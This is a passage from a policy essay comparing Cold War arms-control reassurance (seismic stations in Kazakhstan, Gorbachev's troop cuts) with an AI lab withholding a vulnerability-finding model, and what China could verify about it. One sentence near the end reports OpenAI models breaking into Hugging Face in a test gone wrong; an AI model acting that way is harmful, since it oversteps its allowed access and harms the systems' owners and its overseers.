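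The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev stopped nuclear testing in 1958 and President Eisenhower followed, but in 1961 the Soviets surprised Washington by resuming with about 40 explosions in a few weeks. A White House statement of 19 December 1985, also at the Reagan Library, cited this as proof that moratoria could not be relied on. It left out that Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing.

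Earlier that month Gorbachev had improved his offer. He wrote to Reagan that if the Americans joined the halt, they could send inspectors to the Soviet Union to settle suspicions of cheating. Time reported that the administration, which had dismissed the moratorium as propaganda, suddenly began listening, because Soviet governments had refused such inspections for 25 years. Even so, the White House turned the offer down in its statement of 19 December. One of its reasons was that the United States had to test nuclear weapons as long as it relied on them to deter an attack. This would have applied even if the Soviets had proved their good faith.

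Moscow kept extending its halt in nuclear testing, which lasted nineteen months. A rest between rounds of tests would explain a five-month halt much better than a nineteen-month one, so the evidence that Gorbachev was sincere grew stronger the longer he waited. According to *Soviets to resume N-testing*, a New Zealand newspaper report of the time archived by Papers Past, he declared himself no longer bound by the halt after an American test in early February 1987. The Soviets tested again on 26 February.

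### The seismometers in Kazakhstan

By then a private American group had spent more than seven months listening for Soviet explosions from inside the Soviet Union. Several people had the idea at once. One was Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev. At a conference in Copenhagen in the autumn of 1985, he suggested that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear tests. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said, as quoted by von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. All three took part in the events they describe.

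The scientists needed permission from both governments. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. Velikhov obtained his government's approval within days, and the two sides signed an agreement on 28 May. Cochran (1987) recalled in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an American export licence in just over a week. American seismologists had their first station working on 9 July.

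That same day the Soviet leadership passed a resolution in support. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations* (1986) tells the Foreign Ministry to inform Washington that Moscow backs the scientists. It also orders the propaganda department to publicise the project with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations. The project was a publicity exercise, as sceptics in Washington might have guessed, but it also let foreigners take instruments into a secret military area, and the publicity did not affect their measurements.

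An underground explosion shakes the earth for thousands of kilometres, but a small one is hard to tell from an earthquake. The two are easiest to tell apart in fast vibrations. In 1979 a Norwegian station picked out a Soviet test of only half a kiloton, equal to 500 tonnes of TNT, at higher frequencies than seismologists usually studied. Fast vibrations fade with distance, so nearby stations record them better. By the end of August 1986 the Americans and their Soviet colleagues had three stations in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the test site. The stations stood on granite, and the teams later put their most sensitive instruments in boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, away from surface noise.

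Opponents of a test ban said the Soviets could muffle an explosion by a factor of 300 by setting it off in a huge cavern. Cochran cited a study that assumed such muffling and still found that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton.

The first recordings reached Moscow in July 1986, in time for a conference of scientists that included a session with Gorbachev. They showed "earthquakes but no tests", as von Hippel writes in the memoir *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021). The American government presumably knew much the same already from satellites and distant stations. But now anyone could see it, and Moscow had let the foreigners in.

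Both governments limited the project in different ways. When the Soviets resumed testing, they made the Americans switch off their instruments around each explosion. An officer flew in a few days ahead to seal the equipment, and another came the day after. The seismologists had trouble getting to the stations to restart them, so the stations were off about half the time that spring. Cochran thought this did little harm, since the purpose was to show that scientists could detect a secret test, and the NRDC now had advance notice of the announced ones. The Soviets could have abused their power to shut down the stations, but an unexplained shutdown would itself have been a warning.

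The Reagan administration let the equipment leave the country but obstructed the return visits. It would not let Soviet seismologists go to the proposed sites in Nevada unless they watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of Washington's preferred measuring method. The Soviet government refused, so the visitors could stay only seven days. They had to work from California, choosing the Nevada sites from slides, maps and rock samples, and did not reach Nevada until 1988.

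The readings also bore on an American accusation that some Soviet tests had exceeded the agreed limit of 150 kilotons. The rock under Nevada absorbs more of an explosion's energy than the rock under Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looks bigger from far away than an American one of the same size. Researchers had already concluded that Washington was allowing too little for this difference, an error that contributed to American distrust. Cochran reported that the first data from the stations were consistent with Soviet compliance.

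In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues say the stations dramatically affected that vote. But the Senate took six more years to agree to a halt, and the Soviet Union no longer existed when President George H. W. Bush signed one into law in October 1992. Historians disagree about the influence of private groups in general. Drawing on research in Russian archives, Evangelista concludes in *Unarmed Forces* that such groups sometimes played a crucial part in moderating Soviet policy by bringing information and ideas into a closed society. His publisher concedes that many observers think their influence was negligible.

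Velikhov continued to invite people in. In 1987 members of Congress, journalists and NRDC staff visited a huge radar in Siberia that the United States said broke a treaty on missile defence. They found that it was an early-warning radar in a place where the treaty forbade one, but that it was unsuited to directing a battle against missiles, which some Americans had feared was its purpose. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and workers began to take the radar down. Because the visit had supported the American charge of a violation, it is unlikely to have been a propaganda tour.

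### The troop cuts of December 1988

Gorbachev made his largest unilateral offer at the United Nations on 7 December 1988. He said the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 people over two years. It would give up 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union, and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. It would also withdraw landing and river-crossing troops, which an army needs mostly if it plans to advance.

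American intelligence had not expected Gorbachev to announce a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops. Two weeks earlier, analysts had written that Moscow would rather trade cuts with NATO than make them alone, and that if it did announce a unilateral reduction, it might really be reorganising its units to fight a longer war. Douglas MacEachin, a leading CIA analyst of the Soviet Union, was testifying to senators behind closed doors while Gorbachev spoke. He told them that if his office had predicted a cut of 500,000 a week before, "we would have been told we were crazy", and that it had struggled to get a hearing for a cut of 50,000 or 60,000 (National Security Archive, 2018).

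The incoming administration of George H. W. Bush was unimpressed. Brent Scowcroft, who became national security adviser, later dismissed the speech as a "largely rhetorical flourish" and feared that it would lull the West into relaxing. The Pentagon had the same worry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin 'Gift' of Troop Cut* (1988). On the day of the speech, Italy's defence minister complained to an American envoy that parliaments were becoming "infected with the sense of diminished threat". Some officials evidently feared the cuts because they expected other people to believe them.

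There were also better grounds for doubt. RRCHNM's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*, a page by a history centre at an American university, notes that Soviet forces in Europe would still be larger than NATO's after the cuts. Gorbachev was also hiding the true level of Soviet military spending, which he put at more than twice America's. He told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that if it published the real figures, "all our new thinking and our new foreign policy will go to hell". After the speech he again opposed publishing them.

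Analysts spent the next months counting the tanks leaving Eastern Europe. The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989), based on information up to 1 September, judged the withdrawal "real" and about half finished. Moscow had removed up to 2,800 of the 5,300 tanks it had promised to withdraw. The completed programme would leave 24 Soviet divisions in the region, down from 30.

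The analysts also found broken promises. Soviet spokesmen had said that the tanks leaving Eastern Europe would be scrapped, but the army was sending many of them to units inside the Soviet Union to replace older models. Much of the artillery from the departing divisions had stayed behind to strengthen the divisions that remained. The analysts thought generals would naturally carry out an order from above this way, and concluded that the Soviet ability to attack was still falling a great deal. They noted that Moscow was under no obligation to finish and could change course, but thought it would not cheat for a small advantage when the West would quickly find out.

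Analysts could not tell from tank counts what Gorbachev wanted. The same memorandum lists goals that a hostile leader could have shared: making the West feel safer, encouraging NATO to spend less, and saving money. In a broader 1989 intelligence estimate, some analysts thought Moscow wanted a rest from the competition and might return to its old ways once its economy recovered, while others saw a lasting change in how it defined its interests. The Soviet documents later supported the second group.

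Events then weakened the sceptics' case. In late 1989 communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and the Soviet troops still stationed there stayed in their barracks. In April 1990 American intelligence judged that the cuts had fundamentally weakened Soviet military power, according to RRCHNM. NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe that November, and the superpowers signed one on long-range nuclear weapons in 1991. The National Security Archive's editors think Washington's suspicion lost at least a year in which much deeper reductions were possible. Whether they are right depends on what Gorbachev could have delivered, and his own generals were turning against him.

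Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses extensive archives to argue that leaders who start out hawkish tend to read even concessions that require real sacrifice as tricks or signs of economic trouble. She found that leaders give great weight to personal impressions, while intelligence agencies concentrate on weapons they can count. Her account fits the American response in 1988 well. Reagan had met Gorbachev at four summits and liked him, Scowcroft expected manipulation, and intelligence analysts focused on the number of tanks.

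Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, looks instead at the risk to the person making the offer. In nine Cold War cases, he finds that American policymakers believed Soviet reassurance when Soviet leaders had visibly gone against powerful groups at home. Gorbachev did this by keeping the full figures from the Politburo and overriding his generals. He also lost Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev as chief of the General Staff, which became public on the day of the speech. Military anger contributed to the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

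### Four questions to ask of each case

| Case | Was the giver ahead? | Could the rival see the step? | How quickly could the giver reverse it? | Did it reduce the power to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes, it alone had the bomb | It could see the offer, but Washington had not yet done anything | At once, since the bombs stayed in American hands | Not until controls were working |
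| Nixon's renunciation | No clear lead in germ weapons, but it had a huge nuclear arsenal | It could see closed sites, but could not rule out secret ones | Over months or years, or faster in a hidden laboratory | Yes, though nuclear weapons remained |
| Test moratorium | Disputed: Reagan said the Soviets were ahead | Yes, from a distance and then from Kazakhstan | Quickly | No, it only slowed new weapons |
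| Troop cuts | Yes, in tanks and troops in Europe | Yes | Slowly, and in public | Yes, substantially |

The Soviet Union's lead probably helped it to be believed in 1988, because Gorbachev had a real surplus to give away. He also gave up part of it first, whereas the United States, which was further ahead in 1946, proposed to give up its advantage last.

Visibility wasn't enough either. By the summer of 1986 there was no serious doubt that the Soviet Union had stopped its nuclear tests, but Washington still refused to join the halt. The halt removed no Soviet missiles, and Gorbachev could end it at any time. The troop cuts removed forces and were harder to reverse. To return its forward tank divisions to East Germany, the Soviet army would have had to send thousands of tanks west by rail, in view of satellites. NATO would have had warning, so it could relax somewhat without trusting Gorbachev.

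The troop cuts may have worked mainly because American officials could benefit from them without first settling their argument about Gorbachev's motives. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, adds that rivals must be able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and that neither attack nor defence can have the advantage. River-crossing troops meet these conditions better than a model that finds software flaws. Kydd's theory of reassurance also requires trustworthy states to be more willing than others to take risks for cooperation.

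Four cases are too few to establish a rule. The troop cuts came last, after years of summits and a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, so Gorbachev's earlier concessions may be part of the reason the cuts were believed. The moratorium may have been one of the concessions that helped, even though it did not achieve its own aim.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

On these four questions, withholding a model like Mythos Preview looks most like the Baruch Plan. The lab is ahead, keeps what it has, and can change its policy in a day without losing any ability to attack. In one respect it resembles Truman's secrecy law even more, since the lab is declining to share a dangerous technology and has not offered to give it up. Secrecy was a sensible way to keep the bomb from spreading, but a country protecting a monopoly would have done the same thing.

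Physical differences make a lab's restraint harder to prove. Tanks are big, and moving them takes many people, which others can see. If a lab deleted a model in front of Chinese witnesses, they would still have to wonder whether there was another copy, which could be back in use within hours. A nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan shook instruments in Norway, but a model searching for flaws in a Chinese bank's software may leave no trace outside the building where it runs. Germ weapons are the closer parallel because a small hidden laboratory could hold what mattered, and disbelief did the most harm in that case. Checks designed for AI systems would have to account for how easily a model can be hidden.

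Rival governments also have less time to judge an AI lab's restraint. Washington took about nine months to become convinced that Soviet tanks were really leaving. Five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, an open Chinese model could build exploits about as well. A government that took nine months to decide would often do so after the lab had lost its lead.

None of the actors in the Cold War cases was a company. The NRDC came closest, but it monitored other people's weapons and had none of its own. Gorbachev could reduce Soviet power because he commanded the army he was cutting. Anthropic does not command the National Security Agency, so its restraint could not have reduced American power in the same way. The company's dispute with the Pentagon did resemble Gorbachev's with his generals, since it opposed a powerful domestic group at its own expense, but the bans it defended did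 not make Beijing safer.

The Kazakh stations suggest a more modest role for private bodies. Scientists arranged in weeks what the two governments had failed to agree on for decades, partly because an environmental group could sign an agreement without conceding anything on Washington's behalf. But the scientists still needed an export licence from one government and a Central Committee resolution from the other, and US visa rules delayed half the project for two years.

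## What a rival government could check

A Chinese official who cannot work out why Anthropic withheld a model can still ask what has happened to it since. Four claims would settle most of the official's worries if somebody could confirm them:

1. Nobody is using the withheld model against China.
2. Software makers repair the flaws it finds, and nobody stockpiles them.
3. The lab is not hiding a stronger model.
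4. The rules on who gets access follow risk, not nationality.

American officials would want the same assurances from a Chinese lab that withheld its best model. In either country, the lab or its government would have to let someone examine the evidence, and that person would learn other things too.

### The price of an inspection

Rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though when both build more, they end up poorer and about as secure as before. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) attributes this to the problem of monitoring. A state will hold back only if it can see that its rival is holding back too, but monitoring good enough to show this can also show the rival where the remaining weapons are and how to destroy them. An agreement needs a level of monitoring that reassures one side without endangering the other, and often there isn't one.

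Coe and Vaynman tested this on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. They estimate that failures of arms control in these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq is the clearest case. To look for hidden weapons, United Nations inspectors had to enter sites belonging to the security services that also protected Saddam Hussein from assassination. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services, as newspapers reported in 1999.

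A deposit of 20, forfeited if inspectors catch an attack, would deter a dishonest lab from an attack worth 15 if inspectors caught every attack. If they catch only a share *s* of attacks, the deposit deters the lab only when 20*s* is more than 15, so *s* must be above 0.75. But closer inspections also reveal more of an honest lab's secrets. If that lab values the rival's trust at 8 and loses 12*s* in secrets, it agrees to inspections only when 12*s* is less than 8, so *s* must be below 0.67. No inspection meets both conditions, so the honest lab cannot earn the rival's trust this way.

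If engineers redesigned the inspection so that the lab lost only 9*s*, the honest lab would accept inspections that caught up to 89 per cent of attacks, and those that caught at least 75 per cent would work. These figures are invented, but much of the research on verifying AI agreements aims at this kind of redesign.

A weak check might also be enough for a rival government. Patell and Guest point out that a foreign government is unlikely to be sure that American AI could threaten its survival, or that Washington would want to use it that way. A government with those doubts needs only enough extra reassurance to keep it from doing something drastic.

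### Use against China

Anthropic would first have to make this claim, and it may be unable to do so truthfully because its engineers have reportedly helped the National Security Agency use Mythos.

Beijing can observe attacks on Chinese systems, which investigators usually trace through reused code, rented servers and the hours the attackers keep. These clues would reveal little about an AI model, because an intruder can use ordinary tools to exploit a flaw that Mythos found. Chen Yixin, the security minister, named Mythos as a threat without claiming that anyone had used it on China. Perhaps nobody had, or nobody in China had noticed. If somebody had noticed, Chen also had a reason to keep quiet, because an accusation with evidence would show American spies how China detects them.

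The better evidence is in the lab's records. Anthropic can monitor requests to its models, which is how it finds the hackers it describes in its threat reports. An auditor could search those records for Chinese network addresses and for software that only Chinese organisations use. But the auditor would also see what Glasswing's partners had asked about their own unrepaired systems, and perhaps what American agencies had asked about systems belonging to others. If an agency ran its own copy on classified machines, Anthropic might have no records of that use.

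It is hard to think of an auditor both governments would accept. Washington might let an American with a security clearance see everything, but Beijing would have little reason to believe the result. Beijing would believe its own inspector, whom Washington would never admit. A neutral body could read the records and announce only whether it had found any use of the model against Chinese civilian systems.

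Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something. Some internet companies used to publish regular statements that they had received no secret government orders, so that readers would infer an order when the statement disappeared. If the neutral body reported no attacks in March and published nothing in April, Beijing would know roughly when to start searching its networks. American intelligence agencies would therefore probably oppose the arrangement, even in months when they had nothing to hide.

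### Repaired flaws and stockpiled ones

Outsiders can check much more about the flaws themselves. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws its models have found, which the security firm VulnCheck reviewed critically in November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the firm counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent of the 5,083 were marked as fixed.

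The 4,866 unrepaired flaws would make a poor stockpile, though a suspicious reader could take them for one. A spy agency wants a flaw that only it knows about, and Anthropic has reported these to the people whose job is to fix them. A shortage of labour better explains the backlog, because volunteers maintain much open-source software and a model can find flaws much faster than they can write and test repairs.

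The backlog is still dangerous to anyone outside the small group that knows the details. An agency that learned of a flaw at the same time as its maintainers could use it for months without hiding anything from them. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, American officials also decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Even if Anthropic reported everything it found, the US government could therefore still have a stockpile from other sources.

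Chinese users benefit from the 217 repairs nearly as much as Americans do, provided they run the same software and install the updates. Some will get the repairs later. For example, Kylin, an operating system common in Chinese government offices, is a version of Linux, and its makers have to add Linux repairs to it themselves.

For the other 4,866 flaws, a Chinese hospital is in the same position as most American hospitals and any other organisation without inside information. Only Glasswing's members are better off. Beijing would most like to know how early each member heard of a flaw, but a ledger of reports and repairs does not record this.

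Anthropic could also warn Chinese software makers early, but a Chinese regulation in force since September 2021 requires makers of network products to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. A private warning to a Chinese company would therefore soon reach the Chinese state, possibly before anyone had written a fix. US officials would raise the same objection that Beijing makes to Glasswing.

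The hashes that Anthropic published for unrepaired flaws allow a stronger check. A neutral body could pick 30 of them at random and ask the company for the text behind each one, along with proof that the maintainer had received it. If Anthropic had failed to report a tenth of the flaws, a sample of 30 would include at least one unreported flaw about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). The body would learn the details of only 30 dangerous flaws, and could keep them secret until the repairs came out.

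This would show that Anthropic was honest about the flaws on its list. It could not show that the list was complete, because a company that wanted to hide a flaw would not publish its hash. The same problem applies to Chinese firms. The Chinese firm 360 said its model had found thousands of flaws, and a foreign government would like to know who has heard about them.

### A stronger model in reserve

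A lab's claim that it has no stronger model than those it has released would often be literally false, because labs test models for weeks or months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A promise to disclose every model above an agreed capability level, including any the lab did not plan to sell, would be more useful. Inspectors would then look for undeclared models.

The usual proposal for detecting a secret training run is to account for computing power. The chips that train a frontier model come from a few factories, fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count them and ask what each had been used for. Suppose a training run occupies 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. The same chips provide 36.5 million chip-days in a year. Even if the lab's records explain 90 per cent of that time, the unexplained 3.65 million chip-days would be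 enough for a secret run two-fifths as large.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a way that inspectors might test such accounts. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The lab would later hand over a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches to see if they produced the same fingerprints. A lab that had used the chips for something else could not easily supply a record that matched the fingerprints. Somebody would also have to track chip sales, since otherwise the lab could train a secret model on chips that recorded nothing.

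*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six largely independent ways states could eventually check each other's compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on monitoring devices that inspectors would attach to them. The other three depend on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Much of this technology does not exist yet, and nobody has tested the rest against someone determined to cheat.

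The separate devices are the most direct way to check a lab without exposing its secrets. A device could copy a random sample of the data going into and out of a group of chips. A computer that both governments had helped build would then repeat the calculation, report whether it matched the lab's declaration, and erase the data. The inspectors would never see the model. But each government would have to trust that the other had hidden nothing in the shared computer, and Mythos makes it easier to hide things in computers.

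Some researchers want the accounts to cover far smaller installations. Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It would require monitoring of every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, including those at many universities and ordinary companies. They set the limit low because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

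Accounts of computing power also become less reliable each year as methods improve. A lab can improve a model it has already declared by training it further on one kind of task or giving it better tools, and neither necessarily takes much computing power. It can also copy much of a stronger model's ability into another model through distillation. Inspectors who arrive after a model is finished could count every chip in the building correctly and still miss the file that holds the model's weights.

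Negative claims are hard to prove. Anthropic can prove that it reported a flaw by producing the report, but nothing it produces can prove that it has no other model. Beijing would have to search for one, and finding nothing is weak evidence unless the search was very likely to succeed. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of an undeclared model at 0.30, and its inspectors have a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. After a clean inspection, the chance is still (0.30 × 0.5) ÷ (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70) ≈ 0.18. Inspectors with a 90% chance of finding it would bring that down to 0.04. The chance would begin to rise again after they left, since the lab could start a new training run the next day.

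### What METR saw and what it could publish

Anthropic has already let METR, an outside non-profit in California that measures what AI models can do, use some of its internal data to study how quickly the company's models were improving. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

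Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could speed up other developers. METR's readers therefore got a conclusion without much of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but a lab that only wanted to protect its lead would have given the same one.

METR does not seem to have simply repeated what Anthropic wanted. It disclosed that the redactions covered most of the best evidence, and it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This matters because evaluators can depend on companies for access. A Chinese official might still ask why an American group should be the judge, and might want a Singaporean or Swiss group to see the same data. Anthropic would then have to trust another group with material it considers dangerous to publish.

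METR was also studying the pace of research, so its work cannot show whether Anthropic has an undeclared model. Its main finding was bad news for Beijing. A rival that had worried about a fixed American lead learned that the lead might be growing faster than Anthropic had said. An accurate report may confirm a rival's fears rather than calm them. Still, a government that learned this from an evaluator Anthropic chose might more readily believe the company's next disclosure.

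### Risk or nationality

The access rules are the easiest of the four to observe, and the claim about them is currently false. Anthropic refuses companies under Chinese control, whatever they want a model for, and the US government's June order barred even allies. Anthropic could still make the narrower claim that applicants who present the same danger get the same answer.

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending out pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. A research group could run a similar test without entering Anthropic's offices. It would ask a Chinese, a Korean and an Indian hospital with similar systems and security to apply for restricted access on the same day, and compare the replies. Three hospitals would prove little, though, and a larger study would take up the time of the staff who vet applications.

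Anyone who saw enough of the lab's decisions could work out what its vetters were looking for, and hackers would then know how to build a convincing fake hospital. The risk is real, since Chinese-speaking hackers have already used Claude without official access.

Anthropic and Beijing disagree mostly about what counts as a risk. Anthropic thinks that control by the Chinese Communist Party is itself a danger, because the Party could order a company to hand over whatever it learned, so it sees a rule about ownership as a rule about risk. Beijing regards the same rule as discrimination. On 16 November a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. According to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, she answered that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form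 closed, exclusive circles. A study of hospital applications could show that nationality affects the outcome without settling this disagreement, because Anthropic might readily agree that it does.

China's draft export rules would also treat foreigners differently, so neither government is in a strong position to demand that the other give foreigners equal treatment.

### The incident channel

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks would give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Coe and Vaynman think this kind of exposure prevents agreements, but the former officials presented it as a reason to hold the talks.

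Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that AI came up again in September, during trade consultations just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Xinhua also reports that Xi told Trump at the White House on 24 September that the two countries should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and proposed that they continue their AI dialogue and work together to prevent misuse.

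Two days later both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they had also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the president's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

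Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest account of the plans in a speech on 10 November. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue is meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

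Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, but there is no public sign that the dialogue took place. Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting mentions neither a session nor the channel. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump wanted more cooperation on superintelligence. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan, but the plan is for the relationship as a whole. Writing for the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as due that month.

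Bessent claimed one result in a television interview on 20 November, saying that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him first on "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then on "major" military operations only. The first promise covers far more, since armies make thousands of small decisions for every major operation. Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions.

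Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. An outsider would struggle to tell whether an officer had considered a strike or merely approved one that a machine had prepared. Records of the decision might show this, but an army is unlikely to share them with a rival.

Of the four claims, the one about the channel bears most directly on whether somebody is using a model against China, though it would help mainly after an accident. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing might have spent the first hours preparing for an American attack. A quick call could have told them that the break-in was a test gone wrong and how to stop it. But a real attacker could make the same call, so Beijing would want OpenAI's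 records before it relaxed.

The channel could also carry warnings about serious flaws in software that both countries use. This would answer part of China's complaint about Glasswing, and Chinese engineers could confirm each warning themselves. Neither government has announced that it will do this. The planned exchange on testing is somewhat more relevant to hidden models, but officials can describe how they test a model without revealing which models they have tested.

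The announcements do not address the access rules. On 16 November, in the week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened related rules by further restricting China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. After the summit, Bessent argued that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports the two leaders' disagreement that day.

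Abiri thought the channel was a good first step, but pointed out that an alert system works only after something has gone wrong. Abiri thought the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, but American policy stands in the way. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
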